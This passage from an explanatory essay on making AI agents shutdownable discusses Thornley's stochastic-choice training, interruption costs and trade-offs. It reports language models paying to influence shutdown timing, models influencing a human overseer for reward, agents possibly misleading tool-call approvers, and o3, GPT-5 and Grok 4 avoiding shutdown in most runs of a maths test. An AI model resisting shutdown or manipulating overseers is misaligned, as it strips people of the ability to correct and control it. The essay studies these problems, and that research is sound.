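where i is the number of the round, a is how often the agent chose the same length in earlier rounds, k is the number of lengths available, c is the coin's value and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length. The number λ is between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that chose the long run in each of the first four rounds gets 0.81 times the basic reward for choosing it again, and 1.23 times for switching. Since the agent can't remember what it chose, its best policy is to pick a length at random and then collect as much as possible.

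In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, Thornley and colleagues first showed that simple agents could learn this. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to neural networks on grids they hadn't seen before. The agents collected 74% of the coin value available for the run length they chose, compared with 64–67% for agents with an ordinary reward. A small language model given 1,000 similar choices in words picked the long run 436 times and the short run 564 times, and it always picked the best coin for that length.

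The agent is trained to choose randomly between run lengths, but in use it should reliably refuse to give anything up for a longer run. Cullen and colleagues gave language models 100 prompts in which they could gain a higher expected reward by influencing a human overseer. The ordinary model did so 91% of the time and the specially trained one 47%. There were only two options, so 47% is close to chance, whereas Thornley's theory predicts 0%.

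Newer results are somewhat better. *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, a later version of the study, trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and then let them pay to influence when shutdown occurred. Training cut Qwen's average probability of paying from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's from 0.42 to 0.23. Paying was the most likely choice on more than half of the prompts before training and on 1% or fewer afterwards. A trained model that always picks its most likely answer would almost never pay, but one that samples its answers, as many do, would still pay about a quarter of the time.

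### Unfinished work

An agent that ignores the chance of being interrupted may choose actions that do harm if somebody stops them midway. Suppose the coding agent can reorganise a database in two ways. The quick way is worth 80 if it finishes, but stopping it midway leaves the data unusable, an outcome worth −60. The careful way is worth 75 if it finishes, and stopping it midway does no harm, an outcome worth 0. With a 10% chance of being stopped, the expected values are 66 and 67.5, so the careful way is better. An agent that assumes no interruption compares 80 with 75 and chooses the quick way.

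Designers can build cleanup into the interruption policy, so that pressing the button makes the agent restore the old data before it halts. This doesn't help if the agent must halt at once or the data can't be restored. Orseau and Armstrong note that scheduled interruptions, such as an hour's maintenance every night, may need a completely different solution, because the agent should prepare for them without resisting them.

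Thornley's proposal handles this case better because it counts the runs in which somebody stops the agent. With weights of 0.1 for being stopped midway and 0.9 for finishing, the totals are 66 and 67.5, the same as under full expected value, so the agent chooses the careful way. This requires the agent to care about the state in which it leaves the data and the designers to choose sensible weights.

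### Keeping the button working

Soares and colleagues wanted an agent to repair broken safety measures as well as tolerate shutdown. Thornley's agents plan for being stopped, which gives them some reason to stay able to respond to a shutdown signal. But they won't give anything up to repair a broken shutdown button if the only effect is to make an early shutdown more likely. Thornley deliberately limits his aim to agents that don't resist shutdown.

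An agent may also block the shutdown button by accident. In Thornley's example, it builds a paperclip factory on top of the button because that is the most convenient site. He suggests giving people several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is very unlikely to block them all by accident. People would have to maintain and test those mechanisms themselves, or make their upkeep part of the agent's task.

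### Separating interruption from ordinary failure

Q-learning's indifference to forced actions can be harmful when something other than a person forces them. In another of Leike and colleagues' tests, the agent can drink whisky for 5 points on its way to gold worth 50. The whisky makes 90% of the agent's later moves random, so the agent takes much longer to reach the gold. Rainbow drank the whisky because it valued each state as if it could walk straight to the gold from there. A version of Rainbow that used Sarsa's target learned to avoid the whisky.

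Thornley separates the two kinds of failure by defining shutdown as the receipt of a particular signal. His example is a rubbish-collecting robot that can cross a busy road at once or wait one step for a gap in the traffic. If it crosses at once, it has a 50% chance of collecting 4 units of rubbish and a 50% chance of being hit and collecting nothing, for an average of 2. If it waits, it is certain to collect 3. Being hit by a car isn't a shutdown signal, so the robot takes that risk into account and waits. If the designers had counted every kind of stop as a shutdown, the robot would consider only the runs in which it survives, compare 4 units with 3, and cross at once.

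Software agents raise harder cases, such as a person refusing to approve a tool call. If the designers count refusals as interruptions, the agent has no reason to bypass the approval step, but it may keep proposing actions that nobody will approve. If they count refusals as ordinary failures, the agent will propose actions that are more likely to be approved, but it may also gain by misleading the approver.

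### What ignoring interruption costs

Thorstad compares Thornley's agents to someone who reasons that they will be richer if they don't pay their taxes, whether or not they go to jail. Their mistake is ignoring how not paying affects their chance of going to jail.

Thornley gives an example of the same problem. An agent can earn $1 honestly and have a 99% chance of running for another step, in which it earns $100 more, or it can steal $2 and have only a 1% chance of that extra step. Honest work earns $100 on average and theft earns $3. But theft earns $1 more whether or not the extra step happens, so an agent that leaves out the chance of being interrupted steals.

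He replies that people can still shut the agent down and retrain it to care about the law, which they couldn't do if it resisted. This is a real advantage over an agent that steals and can't be stopped, but retraining doesn't undo the first theft, so the reply is weak if the first reckless act could be disastrous.

Thorstad also questions whether agents resist shutdown enough to justify this loss of performance. He cites a test in which 13 models solved a series of maths problems and learned partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of them, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88–95% of runs. With an instruction in the prompt to allow shutdown, the rates fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A stronger instruction, to put shutdown above everything else, reduced Grok 4's rate to 2%. In a follow-up by Google DeepMind researchers,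 telling three leading models exactly how to shut themselves down eliminated the resistance. Clear instructions may therefore be enough for models that follow them, with much less loss of performance, while Thornley's proposal is a backup for agents that don't.
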